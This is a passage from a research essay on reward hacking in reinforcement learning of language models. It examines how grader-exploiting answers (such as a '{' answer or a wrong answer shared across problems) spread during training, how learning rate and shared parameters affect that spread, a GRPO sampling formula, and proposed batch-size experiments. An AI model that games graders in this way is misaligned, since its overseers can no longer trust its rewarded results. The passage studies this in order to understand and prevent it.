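In the experiments on mathematics problems, exploits took over from a much smaller starting share. In the run where `{` started with 4.3 expected rewards per step, it made up only about 8 percent of accepted answers, so in the simplest case its share should shrink.

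A likely reason `{` grew is that it can earn a reward on most problems, whereas a correct answer usually works on only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny language model and 64 multiplication problems. They had the grader accept exactly one wrong answer per problem and varied how many problems shared that answer.

Before training, exploits made up about 13 percent of accepted answers. After training, this share had fallen to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and risen to an average of 16 percent when all 64 problems shared one. That increase is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with a median of 11 percent. At three times the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

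Sharing made almost no difference when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. With common parameters, rewarding the wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others, while rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them. In a simplified version of their model, the wrong answer becomes more likely if the fraction of problems on which the grader accepts it exceeds the grader's overall acceptance rate. Essentially the same condition separates hard from easy problems in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

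### Would a larger batch find loopholes sooner?

Lyu and colleagues always sampled 256 answers per step, so they did not test the setting most similar to population size. Exploitation might require a certain number of rewarded samples, or it might require rewarded exploits to make up a certain share of the samples over enough steps. Their results fit both explanations because the batch size was fixed.

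Doubling the batch would double the number of rewarded exploits per step without changing their share of the batch. If the onset of exploitation depends on that number, it should come in about half as many steps. But the training method averages its updates over the batch, so each rewarded exploit would have about half the influence. If the onset depends on the share, it would come at about the same step, after twice as many samples. In evolution strategies that average over all their candidates, the smaller influence of each exploit likewise cancels the increase in their number.

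It could also matter whether the extra samples are for new problems or for the same ones. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied how the number of answers per problem affects rare correct answers. Suppose a share a of answers to a problem earn a reward, including a share b that are of one rare type. With N answers, the chance that GRPO updates the model on that problem without having sampled the rare type is

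(1 − b)^N − (a − b)^N − (1 − a)^N

The formula depends only on which answers earn a reward, so it also applies to exploits. Suppose 20 percent of answers earn a reward, including the 1 percent that are exploits. The chance that a sample produces an update but contains no exploit is 30 percent with two answers, 75 percent with eight, 82 percent with 16 and 8 percent with 256. In very small samples, all the answers often get the same score, so there is no update. Very large samples usually include the exploit. At intermediate sizes, training often reinforces the common rewarded answers and can push out the rare exploit.

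However, the formula covers only one problem at a time, and an exploit missed on one problem may still earn a reward on another. In addition, Plyusov and colleagues tested correct answers, not exploits.

The experiment was also limited to one model with 1.5 billion parameters and to patterns that Lyu and colleagues already knew. The 33 seeded main runs started from only three fine-tuned models, in which the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the training examples. In the two-pattern runs, the share was 3 to 3.8 percent, closer to the 1 percent at which Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that exploits in fine-tuning data can resurface during reinforcement learning.

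Repeating some of the two-pattern runs with 128 and 512 samples per step would directly test the effect of batch size. A run took about two hours on one graphics processor, so ten runs at each size would take only about 40 hours.
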